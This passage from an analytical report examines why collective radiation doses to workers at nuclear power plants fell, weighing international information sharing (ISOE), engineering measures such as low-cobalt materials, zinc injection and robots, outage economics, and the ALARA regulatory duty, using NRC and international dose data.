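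For reasons like these, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns readers not to judge the quality of a country's radiation protection by its place in the tables. Trends within one country and one reactor type are more reliable evidence, provided the same reactors are running throughout.

### Did sharing lower the doses?

ISOE's sponsors have changed their explanation for the fall over time. In the report for 2002, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency credited regulatory pressure, new technology, better plant designs, water chemistry and operating procedures. Two years later it added the exchange of information and experience, which has stayed on the list since. Neither report separates the effect of exchange from that of the other factors.

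The American record gives some reason to doubt the effect of ISOE in particular. The NRC's average dose per reactor fell by about two thirds before ISOE opened, from 753 person-rem in 1983 to 257 in 1991, and the decline slowed afterwards. This doesn't prove that ISOE did nothing, since the easiest reductions probably came first, but the figures show no acceleration when it began.

But American plants were already sharing information in the 1980s. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to evaluate plants, circulates reports of operating problems and compares plants on measures that include collective dose. Brookhaven National Laboratory ran its ALARA Center for the NRC, which collected and shared research and plant experience on dose reduction. The timing therefore suggests that ISOE was not the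 main cause of the American decline, though sharing through other channels may have contributed.

A direct test would compare members with non-members. The United States is a good place for one because about half of its reactors stayed outside ISOE for years (53 of 104 in 2004 and 56 of 104 in 2010), and the NRC publishes the dose at every reactor. However, there appears to be no published study that compares the two groups or follows a dose-saving technique from plant to plant through the network.

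Such a study would face two problems. Companies that choose to join may already care more about radiation protection, which would make membership look more effective than it is. Non-members also had INPO and could read ISOE's public reports, which would hide part of any benefit from membership.

Membership in the network doesn't guarantee low doses. Finland and Mexico each have two BWRs in it. Finland's reactors averaged 45 person-rem in 2010 and 28 in 2020, while Mexico's averaged 501 and 630 in those years. Mexico then cut its average to 86 by 2022, still more than twice Finland's 39.

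The closest thing to evidence that sharing lowers doses comes from two ISOE studies of particular jobs, which Nuclear Engineering International summarised. One tracked the dose from removing and replacing pipe insulation at 84 European PWRs between 1990 and 1997. In France and Spain the average per reactor fell from 14 person-rem to 8, and in Switzerland from 10 to about 2. In Germany it rose from about 2.5 to 4. Plants reported changes such as insulation in ready-made cassettes, which cut exposure time by at least half, and rehearsals on a mock-up. The magazine attributes the wider fall in doses to the sharing of good practice, but the study did not include a comparison group of plants that did not share.

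The other study found that refuelling doses had been roughly stable since 1990. Plants in the same network made little progress on refuelling, even though they made progress on the other job over many of the same years. Sharing information may help most when someone has a better method to pass on, as with the cassettes.

The refuelling study also compared plants of the same design in different countries. Refuelling doses at Belgium's Westinghouse reactors were closer to those at other Belgian reactors than to those at reactors of the same model abroad, and the analysts saw the same pattern in Sweden, Spain and Switzerland. If technical knowledge travelled easily through ISOE, reactors of similar design should have had similar doses in every country. The analysts suggested that plants learn more from neighbours who speak their language. But plants in one country also share a regulator and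 often the same contractors, which could explain the pattern too. The analysts also found that plants defined "refuelling" differently, and if definitions varied by country, that alone could produce a national pattern.

Canada's refurbishments show learning within a single plant. At Darlington in Ontario, workers received 2,389 person-rem during the first refurbishment, which ended in 2020. They received 1,549 during the second and 1,349 during the third, 44 percent less than during the first. The fourth had already passed 1,500 by the end of 2024, with more than a year to go, so doses did not keep falling.

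Bruce Power, which had earlier refurbished two reactors at its Bruce A station, began refurbishing its first Bruce B reactor in January 2020, when Darlington's crews had nearly finished their first. The collective dose for the Bruce B job was 2,333 person-rem, about the same as for Darlington's first. The two stations did not do identical work, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Darlington's crews seem to have learned a lot from their own previous job, while Bruce gained much less from Darlington's, even though the two companies are in the same province and belong to the same network.

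In one case, the exchange itself seems to have changed what plants did. In 1997 and 2002, ISOE surveyed how much plants and regulators were willing to spend to avoid a unit of collective dose. Most kept the same value between the surveys, and the rest raised it. Many of the increases only kept pace with consumer prices. But some utilities, in countries including Slovenia, Romania, Spain and South Africa, revised their values because they had been too far from the world average, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. A higher value justifies more spending on shielding and better tools, though the survey did not measure whether doses fell as a result.

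Plants can also be slow to adopt a technique they know about. The Gösgen plant in Switzerland credits its low radiation levels to adding zinc to the reactor water, which keeps radioactive cobalt from settling in the pipes. Sizewell B, a member of the same network since at least 2004, plans to start adding zinc in 2027.

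## What did plants do to lower the doses?

The collective dose from a job is the product of three numbers:

collective dose = dose rate × hours per worker × number of workers

The collective dose for the four fitters in the valve repair described earlier was 0.4 person-rem. Halving the dose rate, the crew size or the hours each person works halves the dose, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth. Changing the crew size does little to lower the dose if the total hours in the radiation stay the same. A plant can therefore lower a dose either by weakening the radiation or by getting the work done in fewer person-hours.

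The dose reports that plants send to the NRC do not include hours worked, so the national record cannot show how much each approach contributed. The evidence instead comes from studies of particular plants and jobs. Most of these studies date from the 1980s and early 1990s, when American doses were falling fastest.

### Where the radiation comes from

Radioactive material that leaks into the water from damaged fuel generally accounts for less than 10 percent of the radioactivity outside the core, according to Khan and Baum (1988) in *Worldwide Activities on the Reduction of Occupational Exposure at Nuclear Power Plants*. Most of the rest comes from the corroded metal described earlier. Some of this metal settles on the fuel, where neutrons turn its ordinary cobalt into radioactive cobalt-60, and later comes loose. Khan and Baum attribute about 80 percent of the dose from a plant's radiation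 sources to cobalt-60.

Cobalt-60 matters so much partly because it decays slowly. Saaymans (2018), in *Dose Reduction Benefits of Zinc Injection into the Primary Cooling System*, gives its half-life as 5.3 years. Cobalt-58, which forms from nickel, has a half-life of 71 days. Nitrogen-16, the main source of radiation around the cooling system while a PWR runs, has a half-life of 7 seconds, so it is gone before outage crews arrive.

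The quantities of cobalt are small. Khan and Baum cite estimates that 33 to 55 grams a year corrode from the tubes of a PWR's steam generators, the vessels where hot water from the core boils a separate supply of water. At a BWR, wear on the valves that control the flow of water to the reactor releases 38 to 114 grams a year.

### Weakening the radiation

Much of this cobalt comes from Stellite, a hard alloy that manufacturers used on valve seats and other surfaces that rub together. One BWR replaced its Stellite-faced feedwater valves with stainless steel ones. After a year, the new valves had worn one-hundredth as much as the old ones, so the change also reduced maintenance.

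Parts inside the core contribute roughly five times as much contamination as parts outside it, because their cobalt is exposed to neutrons for longer. Khan and Baum cite estimates that removing these sources could lower dose rates around components by 30 percent at BWRs, and that replacing one alloy in the grids that hold the fuel rods could lower them by 20 percent at PWRs. These are engineering estimates, not measurements. Replacing working parts early was expensive. The manufacturer Westinghouse calculated in 1982 that it would cost $3,200 per person-rem avoided for one control-rod component and $13,000 for one group of valves, excluding the cost of the outage. Choosing low-cobalt metal was much cheaper when a part needed replacing anyway, and by 1988 every utility that was replacing steam generators did so.

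Chemists can also slow the movement of cobalt by controlling the water's acidity, and they can choose when the cobalt comes loose. At PWRs, opening the system to air for refuelling used to release a burst of cobalt and nickel into the water, which raised radiation levels and delayed the crews. Operators learned to add hydrogen peroxide earlier in the shutdown, which released the metals while the purification system could still remove them.

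Zinc has the best-measured effect of the chemical methods. It takes the place of cobalt in the thin oxide layer on the pipes. Khan and Baum report that 5 to 15 parts per billion of zinc in BWR water reduced the build-up of cobalt-60 on pipes by a factor of 3 to 6.5. In BWRs that also add hydrogen to the water to prevent cracking, the factor was about 20. Ordinary zinc contains an isotope that becomes radioactive in the core, so plants use zinc with most of that isotope removed.

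PWRs began using zinc in the 1990s, and almost 70 used it by 2010, according to *Zn injection in Pressurized Water Reactors* (Betova, Bojinov and colleagues, 2011). Farley 2 in Alabama, the first American PWR to use zinc, did so mainly to stop its steam generator tubes from cracking. German plants, which did not have that problem, used it to lower doses. The Japanese plant Tomari 3 added zinc during testing, before its reactor first started. After its first shutdown from power, surface dose rates on the reactor vessel head and main pipes were 40 to 60 percent lower than at Tomari 1, which had similar water chemistry during its tests but no zinc. This comparison covers only two reactors at the start of their operation. Workers' doses also depend on where people stand and for how long, so they would not necessarily fall by the same percentage.

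Plants can also strip off the radioactive layer with dilute chemicals. Khan and Baum give the example of a steam generator's channel head, the chamber at the bottom where workers reach the tubes. If the dose rate there is 20 rad an hour, cleaning might bring it down to 3, which saves 17 rad for every hour of work. But if better water chemistry has already lowered the rate to 7, cleaning may no longer be worth the cost, so plants cannot just add together the savings from different measures.

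Chemical cleaning worked less well in awkward places. *Radiological Assessment of BWR Recirculatory Pipe Replacement* (Parkhurst, Hadlock and colleagues, 1986) reviewed projects at six plants. Temporary plugs leaked, and the chemicals barely cleaned the pumps. Workers at Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania had to take the pumps apart and blast them with water and glass beads. Cleaning also exposes workers to radiation, but the dose from it at Peach Bottom 2 was 38 person-rem, compared with 1,895 person-rem for the whole project.

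Shielding is simpler. Permanent shielding avoids the dose workers get from hanging and removing lead blankets, which was included in the valve example. Where permanent shielding won't fit, permanent hooks let crews hang the blankets faster. The same reasoning applies to scaffolding. In *Exposure Control During High Maintenance Jobs*, the NRC's Hinson reports that putting it up and taking it down accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the dose in an outage.

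### Spending fewer hours in it

In 1989 the NRC asked the operators of 62 American reactors for their average daily doses. At PWRs, workers together received 0.117 person-rem a day while the reactor ran and 3.65 a day during outages, 31 times as much. At BWRs the figures were 0.441 and 4.00. Hinson concluded that fewer and shorter outages could lower a plant's yearly dose.

A shorter outage lowers dose only if there is less work to do. A plant that doubles its crews to do the same jobs in half the days loses less electricity generation, but its workers receive the same total dose. A longer fuel cycle does remove some of the work, because crews open the reactor less often. If each refuelling outage adds 120 person-rem, a plant that refuels every 12 months averages 120 person-rem a year, compared with 80 if it refuels every 18 months and 60 if it refuels every 24 months. The real reduction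 is smaller, because some repairs depend on how long the equipment has run.

Surry 1 in Virginia completed a refuelling outage in under 24 days with a dose of 70 person-rem, a station record, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Dominion sets new records*. That is about 3 person-rem a day, not far below the 1989 average for PWR outages, so the low total seems to come more from the short outage than from low daily doses.

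Remote tools made the biggest difference where the radiation was strongest. PWR crews repair a leaking steam generator tube by plugging it or by fitting a sleeve inside it. To do this by hand, a worker has to climb into the channel head, where the dose rate can exceed 10 rem an hour, enough to reach the yearly limit of 5 rem in half an hour. Workers who sleeved tubes at San Onofre 1 in California in 1980 and 1981 received nearly 3,500 person-rem, about six times the estimate, partly because new, untested equipment broke down. By 1990 robots could do the work without anyone entering the channel head. Hinson reports that the average dose per sleeve had fallen to a tenth of its 1981 level, and the dose per plug by a similar factor. He adds that robots may not be worth their cost when only a few tubes need work.

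At Nine Mile Point 1 in New York, using a tracked robot to inspect a radioactive waste area exposed workers to 0.3 person-rem, compared with 3 person-rem when people did the job. But Khan and Baum report that for short routine inspections, the extra time the robot took outweighed its benefit.

More reliable parts save the hours that repairs would have taken. Cracks in BWR recirculation pipes, which carry water through the loops that feed the core, forced plants into years of inspection and repair. In laboratory tests, welded pipe made from a low-carbon steel lasted more than 20 times as long as the original kind, and plants used this steel for their replacement pipes.

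Doses fell partly because some work ended. Khan and Baum report that safety changes required by regulators, such as earthquake and fire protection, accounted for 40 percent of the dose at American plants between 1979 and 1983. If that share held in 1983, when the average dose was 753 person-rem per reactor, the changes accounted for about 300 person-rem. The average fell by 420 person-rem by 1990, so finishing the changes could explain up to about 70 percent of that fall. The true share is probably lower, since plants had not finished all of the changes by then, but it was large enough that dose-saving techniques cannot explain the whole early decline.

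### Replacing steam generators, 1979 to 1991

The table shows how the dose from one large job, replacing steam generators, changed. Crews must cut the old vessels out of the radioactive cooling system, remove them and weld in new ones. In 1979, Surry 2 became the first PWR to do this. Workers received 2,141 person-rem from the job, more than four times the average PWR's dose for the whole year. The table uses Hinson's figures, except for the dose per generator, which is each total divided by the number of generators.

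| Reactor | Year | Steam generators | Collective dose (person-rem) | Dose per generator (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry 2, US | 1979 | 3 | 2,141 | 714 |
| Surry 1, US | 1980–81 | 3 | 1,759 | 586 |
| Indian Point 3, US | 1989 | 4 | 514 | 129 |
| Ringhals 2, Sweden | 1989 | 3 | 290 | 97 |
| Dampierre 1, France | 1990 | 3 | 220 | 73 |
| Palisades, US | 1991 | 2 | 484 (goal) | 242 (goal) |

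The dose per generator fell by 82 percent between Surry 2 and Indian Point 3, and the outage at Indian Point 3 was about half as long. Dampierre's total dose was about a tenth of Surry 2's. Palisades expected the lowest total dose of any American project, but it had only two generators to replace, and its goal per generator was almost twice the dose per generator at Indian Point 3.

Crews at Indian Point rehearsed on realistic mock-ups of the generators and pipes, which shortened the work in the channel heads. The plant's operator estimated that the rehearsals avoided 100 person-rem and that chemical cleaning of the cooling pipes avoided another 50. The operator also used automatic cutting and welding machines, closed-circuit television, shielding over the pipe openings and special training, but Hinson gives no separate figures for these.

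Without the rehearsals and the cleaning, the job's dose would have been about 664 person-rem, still less than a third of the dose at Surry 2. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes that nobody measured separately. Hinson attributes the improvement to detailed planning with dose goals, lessons from earlier replacements, and mock-ups. His explanation is plausible, but he did not compare the plants' initial radiation levels, so some of the difference may come from cleaner equipment.

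Experience reduced doses more slowly when plants replaced BWR recirculation pipes. Nine Mile Point 1 was the first American plant to replace them, in 1982 and 1983, and its workers received 1,464 person-rem. The next three projects that Parkhurst and colleagues studied had higher doses: 1,583 person-rem at Monticello, 1,636 at Cooper and 1,895 at Peach Bottom 2. The plants counted different tasks in their totals, so the ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign of steady improvement.

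Peach Bottom 3 then replaced its pipes in 1987 and 1988, with a collective dose of 1,074 person-rem. That was 43 percent below the 1,895 person-rem given above for the earlier job at Peach Bottom 2, or 51 percent below Hinson's figure of 2,200 for that job. The new design had 42 fewer welds to make on site, which saved working hours and left fewer joints where radioactive deposits could collect. Crews cleaned the old pipe before cutting it, put up more shielding and trained on mock-ups. Better ventilation kept the air clean enough that many could work without respirators, which slow people down.

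Parkhurst and colleagues recommended that utilities write an incentive for low doses into the main contract, because contractors' schedules otherwise conflicted with efforts to reduce dose.

### Why some plants had much lower doses

In 1984, fifty radiation protection specialists and engineers from ten countries met at Brookhaven National Laboratory to compare their plants. Baum and Horan (1985) analysed the results in *Summary of Comparative Assessment of U.S. and Foreign Nuclear Power Plant Dose*. Between 1978 and 1982, workers at American PWRs received 1.2 person-rem per megawatt-year of electricity, compared with about 0.3 to 0.4 in France, Sweden and Finland. The gap was wider for BWRs, with 2.1 in the United States, 0.32 in Sweden and 0.08 in Finland. Doses at Japan's BWRs were slightly higher than at the American ones, at 2.2. Baum and Horan found that the plants' age and size explained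 only a small part of the differences.

The low-dose plants had less cobalt in their systems. Swedish and Finnish BWRs used steel with less than 0.05 percent cobalt for most parts that touched water flowing toward the core, and they purified the water thoroughly. Doses fell quickly with newer Swedish designs, from about 0.8 person-rem per megawatt-year at Ringhals 1, which opened in 1975, to 0.06 at the two Forsmark reactors that opened around 1981. Forsmark's doses were low partly because new plants have had less time to build up cobalt-60, but doses at Swedish and Finnish BWRs levelled off after about two years, while those at American BWRs kept rising for longer.

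France built nearly identical reactors, so workers who moved between plants already knew the layout, and it made sense to develop special tools for these reactors. Ontario Hydro in Canada relied mainly on its own trained staff. In the early 1980s its permanent workers received about 80 percent of the collective dose, compared with about 20 percent in the United States, where contractors did most of the work. After high doses at an early reactor, Ontario Hydro's managers made dose reduction a priority in both design and operation in 1970. The company's dose per megawatt-year fell by more than 80 percent between 1972 and 1981, while the American figure moved between 1 and 2 person-rem with no clear trend.

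Some American plants also had low doses. Kewaunee in Wisconsin and the two Prairie Island reactors in Minnesota recorded between 0.08 and 0.5 person-rem per megawatt-year. By 1980 these three reactors had a total of 29 steam generator tube defects, while PWRs that opened before 1974 had an average of 904 each. But few defects did not guarantee a low dose, since Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania had none by 1980 and still recorded 1.0 person-rem per megawatt-year.

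Baum and Horan listed 15 factors and gave each a weight, meaning how many times higher the dose would be at a plant that handled that factor badly. Water chemistry had the highest weight, 1.7. Water purification and low-cobalt materials were each 1.6, special tools and decontamination were each 1.5, and a permanent workforce was 1.3. The 15 weights multiply to about 106, so a plant that handled every factor badly would have about 100 times the dose of one that handled them all well.

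The factors also fall into two groups by how they lower doses. Chemistry, purification, materials, decontamination, surface treatment and shielding weaken the radiation, and their weights multiply to 9.4. The other nine mostly affect the amount of work and how efficiently people do it, and their weights multiply to 11.2. By this reckoning, the two approaches matter about equally. The division is rough, since good chemistry also saves work by preventing tube failures. The authors called the weights crude and subjective, and several factors overlap. For example, plants with a standard design often also share a site and a trained workforce.

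Baum and Horan noted that many participants at the meeting seemed startled by the low-dose countries' reports, including their practice of not using outside contractors, and that some seemed to dismiss these examples as irrelevant to American working conditions and company policies.

### Which savings can a plant make again?

Some measures, such as replacing a Stellite valve or completing a required safety change, can be made only once but reduce doses every year afterward. Others have to be repeated, because radioactive deposits return after cleaning and new crews need training. This difference matters for the later question of whether the improvement levelled off.

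In 1988 Khan and Baum forecast how much each technique would lower doses over the next seven years and after twenty years or more. Both forecasts are relative to the yearly dose at the start of the period. The middle column of the table is a separate classification based on how each technique works.

| Technique | Can a plant repeat it? | Forecast effect, 1988–1995 | Forecast effect after 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
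| Replacing cobalt alloys | Once per part | Low | High |
| Water chemistry | Continuous | Medium | Medium |
| Decontaminating components | Before each large job | Medium | Low |
| Preventing cracks in BWR pipes | Mostly once | Medium | Low |
| Robots | One large saving per task, then smaller ones as tools improve | Low | Medium |
| Operating and maintenance methods | At every job | Low | Medium |

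The high long-term forecast for cobalt assumed that new low-cobalt plants would replace the old ones. This mostly did not happen in the United States, where almost all the reactors running in 2016 had opened before 1994.

A single change can keep lowering doses for years because cobalt-60 decays slowly. If a plant stopped all new deposits, radiation from the cobalt-60 already in its pipes would fall by only about 12 percent a year, taking more than five years to halve. Zinc can speed this up by displacing cobalt that has already settled. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, found that dose rates outside the core kept falling with each additional fuel cycle of zinc injection, and fell faster than they did without zinc.

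## How much of the fall can be credited to the ALARA duty?

Researchers usually measure a rule's effect by comparing people under it with similar people who are not. This isn't possible for ALARA, because the NRC's rule covers every licensee and became binding on all of them at once. Researchers can only compare earlier years with later ones, when much else had also changed, or compare licensees with other industries and countries, which differ in more than their rules.

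Plants under the same rule also had very different results. In the 1989 survey of daily doses mentioned earlier, Hinson reports that outage doses ranged from 0.8 person-rem a day at the lowest PWR to 10.9 at the highest. Baum and Horan found that other American PWRs about the size of Kewaunee and Prairie Island had 2.3 to 23 times as much dose per unit of electricity as those three reactors. Their 15 factors do not include a legal duty to reduce doses, and they explained that no single cause stands out because an analyst would have to control for the other 14 factors to show that one mattered.

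### Rising doses under an early form of the duty

The table sets the main steps in the duty and its enforcement beside the average dose per reactor.

| Year | Rule or enforcement | Dose per reactor (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | The Atomic Energy Commission writes "as low as practicable" into its rules on reactor effluents | 350 |
| 1975 | The NRC adopts the phrase ALARA; the general rule says licensees "should" follow it | 475 |
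| 1978 | NRC staff propose compulsory ALARA programs | 497 |
| 1979 | Three Mile Island accident; the NRC orders safety changes; utilities found INPO | 593 |
| 1980 | The NRC begins appraising radiation protection at every operating plant | 791 |
| 1984 | Doses begin to fall | 708 |
| 1991 | The revised rule says "shall" | 257 |
| 1994 | Deadline for compliance | 203 |
| 2024 | The duty has been binding for 30 years | 53 |

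The figures up to 1978 come from *Occupational Exposure and ALARA*, a 1979 paper by Hinson and Murphy of the NRC's staff. Between 1969 and 1978, the average dose per reactor rose from 178 to 497 person-rem. Reactors were also getting bigger, and the dose per megawatt-year was 1.0 person-rem in both 1969 and 1978, though it reached 1.9 in 1973. The average exposed worker received 0.7 or 0.8 rem a year from 1974 to 1977, but the number of exposed workers per reactor rose from 149 in 1969 to 742 in 1977. Plants handled the extra work by bringing in more people, which kept individual doses steady while the collective dose grew.

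Hinson and Murphy blamed the build-up of radioactive metal in the pipes and a run of unexpected repairs, such as cracked nozzles and pipes at BWRs and failing steam generator tubes at PWRs. The NRC's staff also thought the duty itself was too weak. In July 1978 they proposed making plants' radiation protection programs "inspectable and enforceable". They had considered five options:

- requiring every licensee to run an ALARA program, with inspectors checking it;
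- requiring cost-benefit analyses of major jobs, with a fixed dollar value per person-rem;
- setting yearly collective dose goals for each type of licensee;
- carrying on with guidance and reviews of licence applications;
- adding design rules for reactors.

The staff chose the compulsory programs, but the general rule kept the word "should" until the 1991 revision.

Other evidence from these years suggests that the duty had little force. The NRC examined the radiation protection programs at all operating plants in 1980 and 1981. Its *Worker Radiation Protection Improvement* describes the same deficiencies at many plants, partly because they lacked specific performance criteria. Baum and Horan report that specialists at the 1984 Brookhaven meeting largely agreed that complying with dose limits was fairly easy but applying ALARA was inherently difficult. The specialists wanted to move ALARA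 out of the "procedural and paper-work stage" and into the hands of the people doing the work.

Cobalt was building up in the pipes, so doses would probably have risen under any rule, but the early ALARA duty may still have slowed the rise. The figures show only that a duty in the form of a recommendation did not stop the average dose from almost tripling.

Doses fell more slowly after "should" became "shall" in the ALARA rule. The average dose per reactor dropped by about 11 percent a year from 1983 to 1994 and by about 6 percent a year from 1994 to 2016. If legal force had driven the later decline, doses should have fallen faster after the change. The slowdown is only weak evidence against crediting the duty, because plants had known the new wording since 1991 and had probably already made the cheapest reductions.

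### The work ordered after Three Mile Island

Work on the safety changes ordered after the 1979 accident raised doses while INPO and closer scrutiny of radiation protection were adding to the pressure to lower them. Doses would have fallen when that work ended even if nobody had paid more attention to ALARA.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The estimate that required changes accounted for 40 percent of the dose between 1979 and 1983 comes from a draft report by the consulting firm S. Cohen and Associates for the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. The industry had an interest in showing that the regulator's orders exposed workers to radiation. But the yearly doses are consistent with the estimate. The average rose by 294 person-rem per reactor between 1978 and 1980, close to the roughly 300 that the estimate implies for 1983.

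The kind of work that gave workers their dose offers another check. Plants report dose under six headings, one of which is special maintenance. It covers large, unusual jobs, including plant modifications and major repairs, as opposed to routine upkeep. Multiplying its share of the total by the average dose per reactor gives the following:

| Year | Dose per reactor (person-rem) | From special maintenance | From all other work |
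|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 404 | 82 | 322 |
| 1977 | 570 | 242 | 328 |
| 1984 | 708 | 321 | 387 |

Special maintenance accounts for 79 percent of the rise between 1974 and 1984. Its share of the total then dropped from 45 percent in 1984 to 20 percent in 1988, about the same as in 1974. Doses fell every year, so the average dose in 1988 must lie between the 708 person-rem of 1984 and the 343 that Hinson gives for 1989. Special maintenance therefore accounts for at least 69 percent of the fall from 1984 to 1988, and the dose from all other work fell by at most 29 percent.

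Most of the rise and most of the early fall in dose came from large, unusual jobs. The accident did not cause all of them. Special maintenance had already risen from 19 to 40 percent of the dose in 1976, when plants were repairing cracked pipes and leaking steam generators.

These figures do not rule out that the duty contributed to the early fall. Dose from special maintenance drops when plants do fewer big jobs, but also when they use better methods for each one, as they did when replacing steam generators. ALARA may deserve some credit for the better methods, but it deserves little for the end of the safety modifications, which would have come anyway.

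### The value of a short outage

A plant has a strong commercial reason to shorten outages. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour, each idle day costs the owner $720,000 in sales. If the plant values an avoided person-rem at $10,000, as in the valve example, saving one day is worth as much as avoiding 72 person-rem, which is more than the average American reactor's dose for all of 2024.

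Baum and Horan noted that the need for radiation protection and contamination control frequently extended the critical path, the chain of jobs that determines how long an outage lasts, and that many of the improvements under way cut both costs and doses. A manager with no interest in ALARA would still buy a robot that keeps people out of a steam generator if it finished the job a day sooner. The ALARA duty matters most for measures that lower dose but make the work slower or more expensive overall.

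If shorter outages were the main cause, doses should have fallen most when plants were cutting their idle time. The NRC publishes the share of the reactors' maximum output that they actually achieved, which gives a rough measure of idle time:

| Period | Share of maximum output achieved | Dose per reactor (person-rem) | Fall in dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 80% to 91% | 126 to 107 | 15% |
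| 2001–2016 | 91% to 93% | 107 to 54 | 50% |

Between 1998 and 2001 plants more than halved their lost output, and the average dose fell by 15 percent. The dose then halved over the next 15 years, though lost output barely changed. The 2016 dose was unusually low, but the 2015 dose of 71 person-rem was still a third below the 2001 figure. PWRs had 25 percent more outage days in 2024 than in 2023, but their collective dose rose by only 1 percent. The amount and type of work in an outage evidently affect the dose more than the outage's length does.

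Shorter outages therefore cannot explain most of the later decline. The profit motive may still have lowered doses in other ways, for example by encouraging plants to buy more reliable equipment. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold many American plants to companies that sell power at market prices. Because the sales happened at different times, researchers can test the profit motive better by comparing doses at sold and unsold plants before and after each sale. This would not measure the effect of the ALARA duty, which applied to both groups.

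### Lower recommended limits

The ICRP's 1990 recommendation of 2 rem a year came too late to explain the early fall, because the average dose per reactor had already dropped by 56 percent between 1983 and 1990.

The 2-rem limit probably had little direct effect after 1994. That year, 548 American reactor workers received 2 rem or more. Even if each of them had received 3 rem, holding them all to 2 would have removed 548 person-rem, about 3 percent of the fall in total dose between 1994 and 2016. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because other workers would have received some dose finishing their tasks. Some plants may have redesigned jobs because they expected the NRC to adopt the lower limit, and that effect would be much harder to detect.

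International averages also suggest that the limit was not decisive. Most other countries with nuclear power had adopted limits based on the ICRP's figure by the early 2000s, while the American limit stayed at 5 rem. Yet between 2002 and 2004 the average dose at American BWRs was 164 person-rem per reactor, the same as ISOE's international average. For PWRs it was 83, compared with 85 for ISOE's PWRs and VVERs together. ISOE's averages include American reactors, but since the American averages are so close to them, the averages for the other countries must be about the same too.

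### Peer pressure through INPO

INPO shows managers how their plant's dose compares with the rest of the industry. Hinson attributed the fall partly to the greater emphasis that INPO, industry and the NRC put on ALARA in the 1980s, and partly to the completion of most of the work ordered after Three Mile Island. He did not try to separate the effects of INPO, industry and the NRC. That would be hard because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group of American plants for INPO's effect, just as there is none for the duty's.

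Plants' spending on dose reduction gives some indirect evidence. As noted earlier, plants generally value an avoided person-rem well above the NRC's published figure. A plant that wanted only to satisfy the regulator would have little reason to exceed that figure, so something else must be pushing plants to spend more. Peer comparison and the cost of outages are the obvious candidates, and managers' concern for their workers may be another.

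The rule requires a yearly program review, but plants also typically draw up five-year dose reduction plans, according to *Graded Approach to Long-Term Dose Reduction Plan*, a bulletin from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The bulletin advises plants to match the effort they put into these plans to how well they already perform.

The effect of peer comparison is also hard to separate from that of the duty because INPO can only rank plants that measure dose in a comparable way, and the NRC's rules require plants to measure and report it. The NRC also publishes its own list of plants each year, ordered by average dose. Hinson found that most of the plants his office contacted had an ALARA coordinator, whose job was to build dose reduction into maintenance and operations. Peer pressure would have been less effective without these records and staff. If the duty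 and the rankings each needed the other, the credit can't be divided into fixed shares.

### Other licensees under the same duty

Industrial radiographers are the closest to a group that has the duty but not the other pressures. INPO compares only power plants, and a radiography firm has no refuelling outage to shorten. In 2024 the average radiographer with a measurable dose received 0.50 rem, almost twice what the average reactor worker received in 1994, when the duty first became binding. Of the 2,746 radiographers with a measurable dose in 2024, 102 received 2 rem or more, compared with 7 of 52,082 reactor workers.

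The table compares the four main groups that report to the NRC, using three-year averages because single years vary a lot.

| Licensees | Average measurable dose, 2014–2016 (rem) | 2022–2024 | Collective dose per year, 2014–2016 (person-rem) | 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6,503 | 5,180 |
| Industrial radiographers | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1,581 | 1,296 |
| Nuclear fuel plants | 0.10 | 0.09 | 324 | 311 |
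| Makers and distributors of radioactive products | 0.23 | 0.19 | 146 | 201 |

Under the same rule, collective dose fell by 20 percent at reactors and rose by 38 percent among makers and distributors, where many more people were exposed. Radiographers' average dose fell by about a tenth. This comparison starts too late to cover the steep fall at reactors, and the list of reporting firms changes from year to year as states take over licensing. But it shows that the duty doesn't lead to similar results in different industries.

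The NRC attributes radiographers' higher doses to the type and location of their work. On an oil platform or an elevated tank, a radiographer may have no room to step back from the source and little to shelter behind. ALARA requires only what is reasonably achievable, and a reactor operator, who can use chemistry, robots and shielding, can reduce doses far more than a two-person crew on a tank can. The gap between the two groups may therefore be due as much to their options for reducing doses as to the pressure on them to do so.

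The steepest fall outside the reactors is in internal dose, almost all of which comes from workers breathing in uranium at fuel plants. Across all reporting licensees, it dropped 91 percent, from 1,170 person-rem in 1994 to 103 in 2024. This at first looks like a success for the duty, since INPO doesn't rank fuel plants and they have no refuelling outages.

Much of the fall in internal dose, however, came in a single year. The dose went from 1,170 person-rem in 1994 to 884 in 2001, then to 495 in 2002. Between 2001 and 2002, the number of people with an internal dose of 1 rem or more dropped from 244 to 26. A change this sudden suggests a specific event, such as the closure of a process or a new way of calculating dose.

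The way plants calculate internal dose changed over the period. They estimate it from the amount of material inhaled, using a model of how the body absorbs and clears the material. Licensees may use a model that the ICRP published in 1979 or one from 1994. For uranium that dissolves slowly in the lungs, the newer model gives a dose several times lower for the same amount inhaled. The NRC's 2024 volume lists the model used for each intake record, and about 85 percent of the fuel plants' records for uranium-234, the main isotope by activity, used the newer model's categories. Some of the 91 percent fall therefore comes from the change in model, but we can't tell how much without the amounts inhaled in each year.

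### Countries that applied the duty differently

Around 1975 the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection suggested that plants aim for 0.2 person-rem per megawatt of installed capacity, which Baum and Horan put at about 0.3 per megawatt-year generated. Swedish BWRs came close to that between 1978 and 1982, while American BWRs had more than six times as much dose per megawatt-year. The NRC's staff considered numerical goals in 1978 but preferred compulsory programs. Baum and Horan thought the Swedish goal might have helped, but Swedish plants also had better materials and water chemistry, so the effect of the goal alone is unknown.

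Ontario Hydro's large reduction, described earlier, began with a decision by its own managers. Its number of workers per reactor fell from about 600 in 1970 to about 300 in 1982, while the American figure rose from about 300 to about 1,100. A committed company could evidently make reductions in the 1970s that American plants, under a rule worded as "should", did not make.

Doses can also fall sharply without a change in the duty. Doses at Japan's BWRs rose from 1.3 person-rem per megawatt-year in 1972 to 5.1 in 1977, then fell to 2.1 in 1983. Baum and Horan linked the high doses to detailed inspections during annual three-month shutdowns, and noted that many plants were moving to longer runs between shutdowns.

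### How large could the duty's effect be?

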